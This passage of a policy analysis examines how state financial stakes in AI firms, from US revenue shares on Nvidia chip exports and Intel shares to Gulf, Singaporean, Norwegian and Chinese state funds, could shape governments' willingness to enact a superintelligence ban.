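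Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, described to two congressional committees on 1 December 2026 how he and Trump bargained over the government's share of H200 proceeds. He spoke under oath, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* that Trump first asked for 50 per cent, Huang suggested 15, and Trump decided on 25.

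The 15 per cent deal of 2025 was legally awkward from the start, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars the government from charging a fee for processing an export licence. In January 2026 the administration turned instead to a 25 per cent import tariff, to be charged when chips made in Taiwan entered the United States for testing on their way to China. Huang called it a "licensing fee for inspecting the technology", according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026). He added that Nvidia had never before paid the government a fee or a percentage of revenue. If that is right, the 2025 deal brought in nothing from Nvidia.

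The 25 per cent deal can't have brought in much either. The Commerce Department has licensed nearly 580,000 H200s for China, but in July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a department official, told Congress that very few had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August Nvidia confirmed its first sales, which came to less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue for the quarter, and it wrote off $400 million of unsold H200s. Its next forecast included no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). Sales were low in large part because Chinese officials first blocked the chips and then let in only small quantities.

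#### Was the restriction for sale?

"Chip export controls aren't bargaining chips," Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said in 2025. His criticism has some factual support. The companies had to agree to pay before they could sell, the president set the rate himself, and the rate was higher for a better chip. The House committee also pointed out that the approved buyers include Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

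The order of events counts against the simplest version of the charge, though. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration told Nvidia in July, about three months after the April halt, that it could resume H20 sales. The revenue share came in August. Officials also had reasons that did not involve a fee. Lutnick argued in July that selling China a chip well below America's best would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and Trump later described the H20 as obsolete. One can think these reasons are bad (the second is hard to apply to the H200) and still accept that people in the administration believed them.

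Commerce still bars Nvidia's stronger Blackwell and Rubin chips from China, even though Huang told the committees that Nvidia would "of course comply" if Washington asked for 25 per cent of Blackwell sales as well. A government that wanted only money would have allowed more sales. The evidence shows that payment became a condition of relaxing the restriction, but not that the administration relaxed it for the money.

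The fee gives the government a financial interest in restricting sales while allowing paid exceptions, because it would earn nothing if it either abolished the controls or enforced them without exceptions. For superintelligence, this suggests that a government may accept a system of paid licences more readily than an outright ban, but may also weaken it more easily over time. ControlAI's proposed limits on precursors such as chips would be vulnerable to the same weakening, because they rely on the kind of export control that Washington has begun to waive for a fee.

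### Small sums for a large government

The federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, or $800 million an hour. The table compares that spending with what the government could lose on its present AI interests. The H200 row assumes that each chip sells for $30,000 and that every licensed chip would otherwise be sold. The last row uses Huang's estimate that the Chinese market, which Nvidia has left, is worth $100 billion a year. Huang wants that market reopened.

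| Possible loss | Amount | Share of a year's federal spending | Hours of federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel shares fall 30% from their November value of $24bn | $7.2bn | 0.10% | 9 |
| Intel shares fall 30% from their April value of $36bn | $10.8bn | 0.15% | 14 |
| Intel shares repeat the fall of June to November 2026 | $37bn | 0.53% | 46 |
| 25% fee on all licensed H200s disappears | $4.4bn | 0.06% | 5 |
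| 25% fee on the whole Chinese market disappears | $25bn a year | 0.36% | 31 |

None of these would affect the Treasury much. The Intel losses are also on paper, and the government would realize them only if it sold its shares. The possible revenue from China is more interesting, because it would come every year and tighter export controls would end it at once. But the government can only hope for this revenue, and Beijing can block it.

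The bias formula gives an even smaller result. If the American AI sector is worth $10 trillion, which is only a guess, a $24 billion holding is 0.24 per cent of it. If officials count each dollar the government loses as $1.50, the holding biases them against a ban by 0.12 per cent of society's loss. Federal corporation tax, at 21 per cent of profits, gives the government a far larger interest in the same companies.

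Larger holdings would have a greater effect on the government's finances. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* calculates that 2 per cent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and infers that the government would have a financial incentive to help such companies grow. Trump has talked about buying into Nvidia, and officials told Semafor that he was serious, though he had not yet raised it with the company. If the government owned a tenth of a $3 trillion company, a 30 per cent fall in the shares would reduce the value of its stake by $90 billion, or 1.3 per cent of annual spending, which is enough to be noticed in a budget debate. OpenAI's offer of 5 per cent of its shares and Sanders' proposed public fund would also increase the government's financial interest in AI companies.

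For now the shareholding is too small to explain much by itself. If it influences a decision on superintelligence, it probably does so through the credit that politicians take for it. On 2 July 2026 Trump said of Intel, "I think we made 60 or $70 billion in eight months." The paper gain was about $52 billion even at the record close ten days earlier. A president who talks like this has political credit to lose if the shares fall, and that loss does not appear in budget tables. But a politician can stop mentioning an investment that does badly, and voters who never received a dividend may not notice.

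Prestige could matter more than the financial stake. In the press release announcing the deal (Intel, 2025), Lutnick said the administration was committed to reinforcing American "dominance in artificial intelligence". A superintelligence ban would be hard to reconcile with that aim even if the government sold all its shares.

### The president's own shares

Trump also owns chip shares privately, which is a conflict of interest of the ordinary kind.

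Accounts in President Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, seven months after his administration took a stake in the company. Roytburg reported the purchases in July, based on ethics filings, and wrote that no one had alleged insider trading. The White House told reporters that the president's assets were in a trust managed by his children.

Trump's Nvidia holding is larger. He owned at least $12 million of the stock at the end of 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump owned at least $12 million in Nvidia stock* (2026). The Dispute Index's *Trump Nvidia stock* (2026) includes a Washington Post estimate of between $13 million and $62 million by August 2026, along with the White House's reply. The range is wide because officials disclose values in broad bands. Mollman's *Trump Discloses Hundreds of Stock Trades, Including Nvidia, SpaceX* reports that his accounts bought up to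 $380,000 more in September.

The White House says that independent institutions manage the investments and that neither Trump nor his family can influence what they buy. This is consistent with the earlier account if his children run the trust and outside managers choose the shares. Mollman adds that the September filing does not establish that Trump directed any trade, used inside information or benefited from a particular decision.

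Independent managers reduce the danger of insider trading, because the person with the information doesn't place the order. They do less to stop a president from favouring policies that raise the price of shares he knows he owns, a danger that Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, described to Mollman. The federal criminal law on conflicts of interest doesn't apply to the president, and he can't pass the decision to a colleague, because only he can sign or veto bills.

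If a superintelligence ban cut Nvidia's price by 30 per cent, Trump would lose between $4 million and $19 million by the Post's estimate, a small part of a fortune that runs to billions. His private holding is a clearer conflict of interest than the government's, but it is probably a weaker motive than his wish to beat China.

### Has a shareholding changed a decision?

No public evidence shows that the government's stake in Intel has changed a regulatory decision. Critics have mostly described what might happen. CSIS, for example, warns that investing in one chipmaker could conflict with setting export controls for all of them, but cites no case where this has happened.

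The closest example is the Intel deal itself, in which Commerce dropped milestone and profit-sharing requirements when it took the shares. Those were conditions on a subsidy, though, and had nothing to do with AI safety. The lawyer's suggestion that the administration could help Intel find customers would matter more if officials acted on it, because pressing other companies to buy from Intel would clearly be using public power to benefit the state's investment.

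Trump's treatment of Nvidia may be another example. When Huang resigned after a scandal in the autumn of 2026, Trump pressed the company to reinstate him while owning millions of dollars of its stock, according to CBS News' *Trump owned millions in Nvidia stock as he pressed chip giant*. The stake was Trump's own, not the government's, and he may well have wanted Huang back for other reasons.

Some evidence points the other way. BigGo Finance reports that Washington has tightened its export controls since the middle of November 2026, including those on data centres in third countries that Chinese companies use remotely. It did so just after Intel and other chip shares had fallen sharply, when an owner worried about prices might have waited. But the new controls mainly affect Nvidia's customers, so they are weak evidence of how the government would treat a rule that hurt Intel.

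The government has owned its Intel shares for only about fifteen months, and the full notes of Intel's board meetings are still sealed. Congress has not yet voted on a superintelligence ban, so no one has had to choose between the shares and the ban.

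## Sovereign wealth funds as investors in AI companies

The American government owns part of a company that supplies AI developers, and several other governments own shares in the developers. When Anthropic listed its shares in New York in November 2026, its investors included state funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Singapore. Gulf funds also hold shares in OpenAI and SpaceX, the rocket company that merged with Elon Musk's AI developer, xAI.

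A fund's mandate partly determines how such a holding affects its government's view of a superintelligence ban. A strategic fund has to build a national industry as well as make money, while a portfolio fund only has to earn a return on the country's savings. *When the State Joins the Cap Table* (Iqbal, 2026) draws a similar contrast between Gulf funds, which often combine investment with national development, and Singapore, which separates political mandates from professional portfolio management.

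A ban would cost a portfolio fund money, but the fund could reinvest what remains elsewhere. A strategic fund would also lose its purpose. Abu Dhabi could replace lost dividends by buying shares in banks or drug companies, but those shares would not make it a centre of the AI industry. The people who run a strategic fund act as both owners and promoters of AI, so selling the shares would end only part of their conflict of interest.

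### Abu Dhabi

MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, is the clearest example of a strategic fund. Soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the emirate decided it needed a dedicated vehicle for AI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund, and G42, an AI and cloud computing company, set up MGX in 2024. Circuit's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX envisions $10 billion in annual spending on AI* (2026) reports that MGX expects to reach $100 billion in assets and to help the United Arab Emirates (UAE) turn oil wealth into global technological influence.

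Abu Dhabi's MGX has stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which gave the UAE more private-market exposure to the AI race than any other Gulf state had, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). MENA Startup Digest's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX Doubles Down on AI* reports that MGX also co-led OpenAI's $122 billion funding round.

Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, puts MGX's gain from the Anthropic listing at $20 billion. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026). MGX's stake is worth at least as much as its gain, so MGX probably owns more than 1 per cent of the company.

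MGX has backed three rival AI developers. According to Semafor, it regards them as different businesses, with OpenAI strong among consumers and Anthropic among companies. Holding all three protects the fund if one developer falls behind, but not against a superintelligence ban, which would hit all three at once.

MGX also invests in the data centres that these developers need. Its first fund has invested in Khazna, an Emirati data-centre company, and Vantage Data Centers in North America, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target*. Quartz (2026) also reports a deal to buy Aligned Data Centres. MENA Startup Digest reports a projection of more than 8 gigawatts of AI infrastructure, roughly the output of eight large nuclear reactors. In Abu Dhabi, G42 is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster planned with OpenAI.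 If a ban reduced demand for computing, MGX could lose money on its investments in both developers and data centres, though ordinary AI services would still need some of the capacity.

Some of the money at risk belongs to investors other than the state. MGX's first fund closed at $49 billion in the summer of 2026, and *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) describes it as the first time the emirate had relied on outside investors. They would share any loss, but MGX's managers also have to answer to them, which could make it harder for Abu Dhabi to accept a loss for the sake of public safety.

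The chairman of MGX, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is a brother of the UAE's president. He is also the country's national security adviser, deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi, chairman of G42 and head of the council that sets the emirate's AI policy. If Emirati security officials concluded that superintelligence threatened the country, they would report this to Sheikh Tahnoon, and MGX had just gained $20 billion from Anthropic. This arrangement directly contradicts the OECD's advice to keep ownership and regulation apart.

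Concentrated power could also make a ban easier. A British minister who wanted to give up an AI investment would have to persuade the Treasury, the cabinet and perhaps a parliamentary majority, while Sheikh Tahnoon would mainly need to persuade the president. If he came to believe the warnings about superintelligence, Abu Dhabi could change course faster than most democracies. Outsiders would have trouble relying on that change, since he could change his mind again just as quickly.

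### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) owns Humain, a company set up in 2025 to build data centres, models and other AI products. Humain invested $3 billion in xAI's $20 billion funding round in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and its xAI shares became SpaceX shares after the two companies merged. In late 2025, Humain had also agreed to build a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia with xAI. Humain could therefore lose a customer and part of its investment if a ban stopped xAI from training stronger models.

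Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister, chairs the PIF, Humain and the Saudi Data and AI Authority, which runs the national AI strategy. His offices overlap even more than Sheikh Tahnoon's, because he doesn't answer to a more powerful brother. But Saudi Arabia has less at stake financially in the developers. SpaceX also launches rockets and runs a satellite internet service, so a ban would affect only part of the value of Humain's SpaceX shares.

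Qatar is harder to classify. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), which manages more than $580 billion, first invested in Anthropic in September 2025 and joined both of the company's 2026 funding rounds, according to Zawya. Fortune also lists QIA, with Oman's state fund, among the investors in a December 2024 funding round for xAI. These look like portfolio investments, since QIA bought in alongside private investors.

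But QIA also set up Qai, a national AI company, which announced a $20 billion infrastructure venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield in December 2025. Qatar therefore holds Anthropic shares as a financial investment and also has a strategic interest in data centres. It could sell the shares within months, but it could not sell a half-built data centre in Doha that quickly without a large loss.

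### Singapore

GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, is closer to a pure portfolio fund. It led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026 with the investment firm Coatue, at a valuation of $380 billion. In announcing the deal, GIC (2026) called itself "a global institutional investor" and didn't mention a plan for an AI industry in Singapore. It also co-led Anthropic's $65 billion round in May. GIC (2026) lists Temasek, Singapore's other large state investor, among the significant participants in that round.

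By October GIC had invested more than $4.5 billion and owned about 1 per cent of Anthropic, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026). At the offer price, that stake was worth about $15 billion. If a ban cut Anthropic's value by 60 per cent, GIC's stake would still be worth $6 billion, probably more than it paid. But investors tend to measure losses from the latest price, so GIC's managers would have to explain a fall of $9 billion.

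GIC plans to keep its shares in Anthropic. Chong (2026) reports in *‘IPO and beyond’* that the fund describes its partnership with the company as more than financial backing. A fund that sees itself as a partner may be slower to sell than one that follows an index, even if the partnership involves only advice and introductions to customers, which large investors often provide.

Singapore's separation of politics from investment has limits. Professional managers choose the investments, but GIC's board has long included senior politicians, among them the former prime minister Lee Hsien Loong. The government can also spend up to half of the expected long-term returns on its reserves, which pays for about a fifth of its budget. Ministers would therefore notice a lasting fall in returns, but hardly a fall in Anthropic's value alone, because the spending rule uses expected returns on the whole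 portfolio.

### Norway

Norway's oil fund has no mission to promote AI. Norges Bank Investment Management, part of the central bank, runs it under rules from the finance ministry and invests only abroad. The fund is worth about $2 trillion and owns on average about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed companies. It generally can't buy shares in private companies, which kept it out of the funding rounds that GIC and MGX joined.

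Anthropic's listing changes that. If the Norwegian fund owned its usual 1.5 per cent, the stake would be worth about $22 billion, more than GIC's. It may well hold less at first, because indexes give a lower weight to companies whose shares are rarely traded. Even so, a country can become a large owner of a frontier developer without anyone in its government deciding to invest in superintelligence.

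The managers of Norway's sovereign wealth fund have published a stress test that shows how much the country already depends on AI. In its scenario of a sharp correction in AI shares, the whole fund loses about 35 per cent of its value, or some $700 billion. Norwegian governments try to spend no more than 3 per cent of the fund a year on average, so a lasting loss of that size would eventually cut the money available by about $21 billion a year, or around 4 per cent of the national economy.

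A narrow superintelligence ban would probably do less damage than the stress test scenario, because that scenario describes a general loss of confidence that spreads to other shares. It would be a fair guide only if investors reacted to a ban by giving up on AI altogether.

#### The suspension of the ethics rules

In late 2025 Norway had to choose between the ethical rules for its sovereign wealth fund and the fund's holdings in large technology companies. An independent Council on Ethics advises the fund to exclude companies involved in serious abuses, such as grave human rights violations. In August 2025 the fund excluded the American manufacturer Caterpillar because of how Israel used the company's bulldozers in the Palestinian territories, and the US State Department objected.

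Parliament suspended new ethical exclusions that November while the government reviewed the guidelines. Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister, had warned that the existing rules might force the fund to sell Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, because of their work for the Israeli state. He argued that the fund would no longer be a broad index fund without such companies. All three have invested heavily in frontier developers. Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4 per cent, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

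Norway was willing to exclude Caterpillar, but it balked when the same principle threatened a large part of the portfolio. This is the closest thing to a portfolio state loosening a restriction because its holdings had become too large to give up comfortably. It supports the premise that decision-makers give extra weight to the state's own losses.

American pressure is another possible explanation. Norway is a small country that relies on the United States for its defence, and it had reason to fear the response if it sold shares in three of America's largest companies on ethical grounds, whatever the effect on returns. The ethics rules also bind only the fund, so it stood to give up returns for little practical effect. Amazon would have kept its Israeli contracts whether or not Norway owned its shares, whereas a superintelligence ban would stop the activity it forbids.

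Norway's government appointed an expert committee to propose new guidelines by October 2026. If a company's weight in the index becomes a reason not to exclude it, the largest AI companies will be the hardest to give up.

### How large are the stakes?

The table compares the best-documented holdings with the sizes of the funds and economies behind them. Economy sizes are rounded. GIC does not publish its total assets, so the table uses an outside estimate of about $900 billion. For MGX, it uses the fund's target of $100 billion in assets.

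| Fund | Holding or loss | Share of the fund | Share of the national economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX (UAE) | Anthropic stake, at least $20bn | 20% of target | 3.5% |
| GIC (Singapore) | Anthropic stake, about $15bn | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| PIF, through Humain (Saudi Arabia) | xAI investment, $3bn at cost | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Norway's oil fund | Stress-test loss, about $700bn | 35% | 140% |

Norway's figure covers a fall in the whole portfolio, so it isn't directly comparable with the others, but it does show that a portfolio fund can have more money at risk than a strategic fund. MGX's managers have more reason to care about AI in particular because it is their whole business, while Norway's would be just as concerned about a crash in banking.

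Shares are also the smaller part of Abu Dhabi's interest in AI. The emirate has been building its economic plans around the technology, and the table leaves out its data centres and the influence it hopes to gain. The bias formula, which measures the state's holding against the whole domestic industry, works poorly for these countries because most of the industry they have invested in belongs to foreigners, whose losses they have little reason to count.

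### What can a foreign shareholder do about a ban?

None of these governments can veto an American law. A Gulf state could enact its own ban, but the developers it has invested in do most of their work elsewhere. Its stake matters mainly if the state tries to influence the US government, refuses to join an international agreement or offers developers another place to work.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) lists six ways other governments could influence an American AI company. They could buy shares, regulate its products in their own markets, sue it if it neglects a public mission in its charter, put diplomatic pressure on Washington, invoke international agreements, or, as a last resort, seize its data centres on their territory. Buying shares is probably the weakest of these ways to stop a ban.

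#### Votes

Anthropic's ownership structure gives outside shareholders little power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), each ordinary Class A share has one vote, but a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects most of the board. According to Zinner, the trust elects four directors and the general vote elects three.

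Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, which together make up 28 per cent of the stock. If GIC's 1 per cent stake consists of Class A shares, it would therefore own about 1.4 per cent of the shares that can vote. Those shares together carry 49.9 per cent of the general vote, so GIC would have about 0.7 per cent of that vote. The founders can fill all three general seats without GIC's votes.

A fund with real voting power could press the company to lobby against a ban or move some of its work abroad, though it could not vote for the company to disobey the law. The US committee that reviews foreign investment can guard against this pressure by limiting a foreign owner's votes and access to information, as Bostrom notes.

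#### Withdrawing money

A state's threat to sell its shares if a ban went ahead would have little force, because a government trying to stop superintelligence would have little reason to object if investors abandoned the companies building it.

The sale would not take money out of the company either. Zinner points out that trades between investors after the listing did not change the roughly $117 billion Anthropic had raised after fees and expenses. Selling could still lower the share price and make raising money later more expensive. For companies that still depend on private funding rounds, a refusal to invest again would matter more.

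A threat to withhold more than AI investment might work better. In 2025 the UAE promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, in energy and manufacturing as well as AI. If it linked that money to AI policy, members of Congress whose districts expected the factories might listen. This leverage would come from diplomacy and from money not yet invested, so Abu Dhabi could use it even if it owned no part of Anthropic.

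#### Treaty claims

Some investment treaties let foreign investors seek compensation from a government before an international tribunal, as Sweden's state-owned Vattenfall did when Germany closed its nuclear power stations. The United States has no such treaty with the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar or Norway. Its free trade agreement with Singapore does allow these claims, so GIC may be able to bring one that MGX could not.

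GIC would probably struggle to win an expropriation claim over a superintelligence ban. The United States and Singapore agreed that non-discriminatory rules to protect public safety count as expropriation only in rare circumstances, and a ban that covered every developer would fit the description of such a rule well. Even if GIC won, the tribunal could only award money, so the ban would remain in force. A government worried about many large claims might hesitate before passing a ban, but few of today's state investors seem able to bring such a claim.

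#### Somewhere else to work

A foreign state that invests in AI companies has much more influence if it also hosts data centres. Leahy and Alfour named the UAE as a place where AI companies might move if the United States restricted building at home. Abu Dhabi could offer a developer electricity, buildings and friendly regulation, and as a shareholder it would profit if the developer survived.

The American government could respond by cutting off the supply of advanced chips, which Gulf data centres can import only with its permission. Chips already in the Emirates are harder to control. The American government could still forbid its companies and citizens to use them to develop superintelligence, but enforcing this would require Emirati cooperation. A host state that has invested in AI would have a reason to refuse, or at least to ask for something in return.

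### Bostrom's case for wider ownership

Bostrom wants more countries to own shares in the companies developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). Under his "open global investment" model, one or more companies would build AGI under the laws of a host country and sell shares around the world. In his main example, the company is American, and foreign governments, including rivals, could each buy shares up to a limit, such as 20 per cent. The host would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell.

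He argues that a rival with a share in the leading project has less reason to race against it. Shared ownership would also spread the profits more widely than an American state project, which would leave out 95.8 per cent of the world's population. Because the model relies on existing company law and property rights, governments could start using it without first negotiating a new international organisation.

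Bostrom does not think that shares alone would make China give up its own projects today. He suggests they might make the difference later, if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing risked catastrophe. Rivals could then stop and still profit from the shared project. For supporters of a superintelligence ban, this is the most attractive part of the proposal, because a government that fears being left behind has a strong reason to reject a ban.

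Bostrom says that under the model the American government, as host, could still block dangerous products and even "shut down development of more advanced models" until they met safety standards. Its promises to investors would rule out confiscation but would not restrict safety laws.

Investors may not care much whether a government confiscates a company's profits or prohibits its product, since a shareholder whose stake loses 60 per cent of its value is equally poor either way. Bostrom counts on wealthy and powerful shareholders, in the host country and abroad, to oppose confiscation. He also says that an AGI company might fend off a shutdown by invoking Chinese competition, but would need wider support among political and economic elites to protect its autonomy and profits in the long term. Shareholders recruited to oppose nationalisation would be just as well placed to oppose a ban.

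His proposal to spread data centres across several countries has the same drawback. It would make it harder for the United States to seize everything the company owns and to enforce its own ban.

How strongly a state opposes a ban may depend on the size of its stake. If a ban took $600 billion off the value of a company, a state with 20 per cent would lose $120 billion and might threaten a diplomatic crisis, while a state with 2 per cent would lose $12 billion and might leave others to protest. Lobbying against a domestic ban is therefore likely to be fiercer when a few states hold large stakes than when many hold small ones. But if a ban depended on an international agreement that needed many signatures, fifty mildly reluctant governments could be a bigger obstacle than five very reluctant ones.

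Governments could reduce this reluctance by building on Bostrom's suggestion to reserve shares with extra votes for citizens of countries that agree to a framework for responsible AI. They could write a superintelligence ban into that framework before the shares went on sale. The share price would then exclude any expected profits from superintelligence, so the ban would cost buyers nothing later. Anthropic's investors bought their shares without any such condition.

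## Industrial strategies, and ministries that both promote and police AI

A government could lose from a superintelligence ban even if it owns no shares in AI companies. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) argues that states have begun to nationalise AI through subsidies, purchases, the allocation of computing capacity and shareholdings. "Nationalise" is a strong word, since a subsidy alone gives the state no control over a company, but all these measures give officials a reason to want the industry to grow.

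Once a government has announced how big its AI industry will be in 2030, a ban that shrinks the industry makes it publicly miss that target. A half-empty computing centre embarrasses whoever approved it, even if the money was spent long ago. Companies that started with public money come back for more help, and they employ politicians' constituents. Officials whose careers depend on the industry's growth lose from a ban regardless of who owns the companies.

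A government can't sell its commitment to an AI target as it could sell shares, but it can give up the commitment more easily. It can rewrite the target quickly, or count hospital software towards it instead of new models. How much a ban on superintelligence would interfere with the target depends on what the target measures.

### China

China's main AI plan is mostly about using the technology. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus, sets a target for smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. It puts the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry, in charge of coordination.

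In March 2026 the head of the NDRC, Zheng Shanjie, added a target for AI-related industries to be worth more than 10 trillion yuan ($1.45 trillion) by the end of 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026). Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026) puts the industry's worth at about 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, after growth of 40 per cent in a year. Five more years at that pace would bring it to about 6.5 trillion. The target and the 2025 estimate probably don't cover the same companies, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. The 2025 estimate comes from a research institute under the industry ministry, so a ministry responsible for growth also supplies the figures on it.

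#### The funds

The third phase of China's national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, raised 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) in 2024. According to Fortune (2024), the finance ministry holds the largest stake, alongside state banks and investment firms linked to local governments.

A separate National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund followed in January 2025, with registered capital of 60.06 billion yuan, according to The Standard's *China unveils AI driven investment firm*. Ma and Tan's *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation* (2025) names the industry and finance ministries as its founders. Zhang (2025) reports that the third Big Fund put in the full 60 billion yuan as the only limited partner, so adding the two funds together counts that sum twice.

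The AI fund's best-known investment is a small stake in DeepSeek, a developer of openly available models. DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan in June 2026 at a valuation above $50 billion. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in 20 billion yuan, the internet company Tencent 10 billion and the state fund 1 billion, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026). That would give the fund roughly 0.3 per cent of the company. TechCentral.ie reports that the fund had originally meant to lead the round.

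The fund may have received better terms than the other investors. Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* cites a report, which Reuters could not verify, that outside investors accepted a five-year lock-up and no voting rights, with the state fund as the only exception. A 0.3 per cent stake is too small to decide a vote by itself, but Washington gave up the right to vote its Intel shares freely. Fortune (2026) adds that Liang told investors DeepSeek would prioritise artificial general intelligence over quick profits. A Chinese state fund therefore owns part of a company whose stated goal is close to what a superintelligence ban would forbid.

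Cities invest too, partly to attract developers. Zhipu, a Beijing company that trains large models, raised more than 1 billion yuan from state-backed investors in Hangzhou in March 2025, then 500 million from Zhuhai and 300 million from Chengdu. Shanghai launched a venture fund for AI with an initial 3 billion yuan in July 2025, according to China Daily's *Nation's AI industry hailed as economic growth driver* (2025).

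All these sums are small beside the growth target. If a ban left the industry 10 per cent short of Zheng's target, the shortfall would be 1 trillion yuan, about 17 times the 60 billion yuan the state would lose if the AI fund lost everything. The ministry that announced the target would also have publicly failed to meet it.

#### Shares held for control

The Chinese state also holds some shares for reasons that have little to do with profit. A special-management share, often called a golden share, is a stake of around 1 per cent that gives its holder unusual influence, such as a board seat. In 2021 a company partly owned by a fund of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed a director. ByteDance owns TikTok and develops the Doubao family of AI models.

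A one per cent share of a subsidiary's profits gives the CAC almost no financial reason to protect ByteDance, so the state's share of the loss in the bias formula is tiny. The board seat gives the CAC considerable power over the company because it lets the regulator hear about plans early and object to them. A golden share could therefore make a ban easier to enforce. However, Chinese officials have used this power mainly to supervise online content, and it is unclear whether a director chosen for that purpose would recognise a dangerous training run.

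#### Who restricts

The CAC is the main body that restricts AI in China. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, companies that want to offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must first pass a security assessment and register the service.

The history of those rules suggests that involving ministries that promote AI can soften regulation. The CAC published a strict draft alone in April 2023, but seven bodies, including the NDRC and the industry ministry, issued the final version in July. That version added language on encouraging innovation and exempted developers that do not offer their systems to the Chinese public. Companies and academics had also criticised the draft, so the promoting ministries may not be solely responsible for the changes.

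Regulators also sign plans to promote AI. In December 2025, the CAC and the market regulator issued a plan to spread AI through manufacturing, jointly with the industry ministry, the NDRC and SASAC, which supervises the central state-owned companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated the plan. SASAC has also pressed its companies to invest in computing power, according to China Daily.

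The AI Plus document itself combines promotion and policing. One passage calls for better risk management of state investments in AI, more financial support, full use of public procurement and better security assessments. The next calls for monitoring and emergency response systems. There is very little here of the separation of functions that the OECD recommends. Yet the Communist Party's leaders have authority over all these bodies, and they have closed down whole industries before, including most for-profit school tutoring.

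#### Would a ban defeat the plan?

A narrow ban on superintelligence would leave most of AI Plus intact. The plan contains no target for AI that exceeds human ability, and factories, schools and clinics could reach 90 per cent adoption with models no stronger than today's. Xinhua reports that applications already make up 55 per cent of the industry.

A ban on precursors would be more awkward, because the same plan calls for breakthroughs in AI chips and very large computing clusters. China's support for open-source models would also make a ban harder to enforce, because no government can recall every copy of a model once a developer has released its weights. In July 2026 the NDRC and other departments issued an action plan that promotes open-source development and wider access to computing power around the world, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation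 on AI* (2026).

### The United States

American policy sets fewer numerical targets and puts more emphasis on winning. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. The House Republican Policy Committee summarises the plan's aims as faster innovation, American infrastructure and leadership in international AI diplomacy and security.

A ban conflicts more with the desire to lead in AI than with an adoption target. A country can meet an adoption target with existing models, but it cannot use them to stay ahead of a rival that keeps developing stronger ones. If every country stopped at the same time, however, the United States would keep whatever lead it had. A government that cares mainly about its position therefore has much more reason to resist a unilateral ban than an international one, if it trusts the others to comply.

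#### The Genesis Mission, land and loans

The Genesis Mission makes the federal government a developer of AI as well as a promoter of it. In the November 2025 executive order that launched the programme, Trump compared its urgency and ambition with those of the Manhattan Project (Federal Register, 2025). The Department of Energy is to use federal scientific data and computing power to train scientific models and create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The goal is to double the productivity of American science, according to the department's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). Tech Policy Press lists six priority fields, including biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors.

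None of the six is AI research as such, but an agent that automates semiconductor research might well be able to speed up AI research, which is one of the precursor traits in the Sanders and Casar bill. If the bill covers government laboratories, which is unclear, it could outlaw part of the president's programme.

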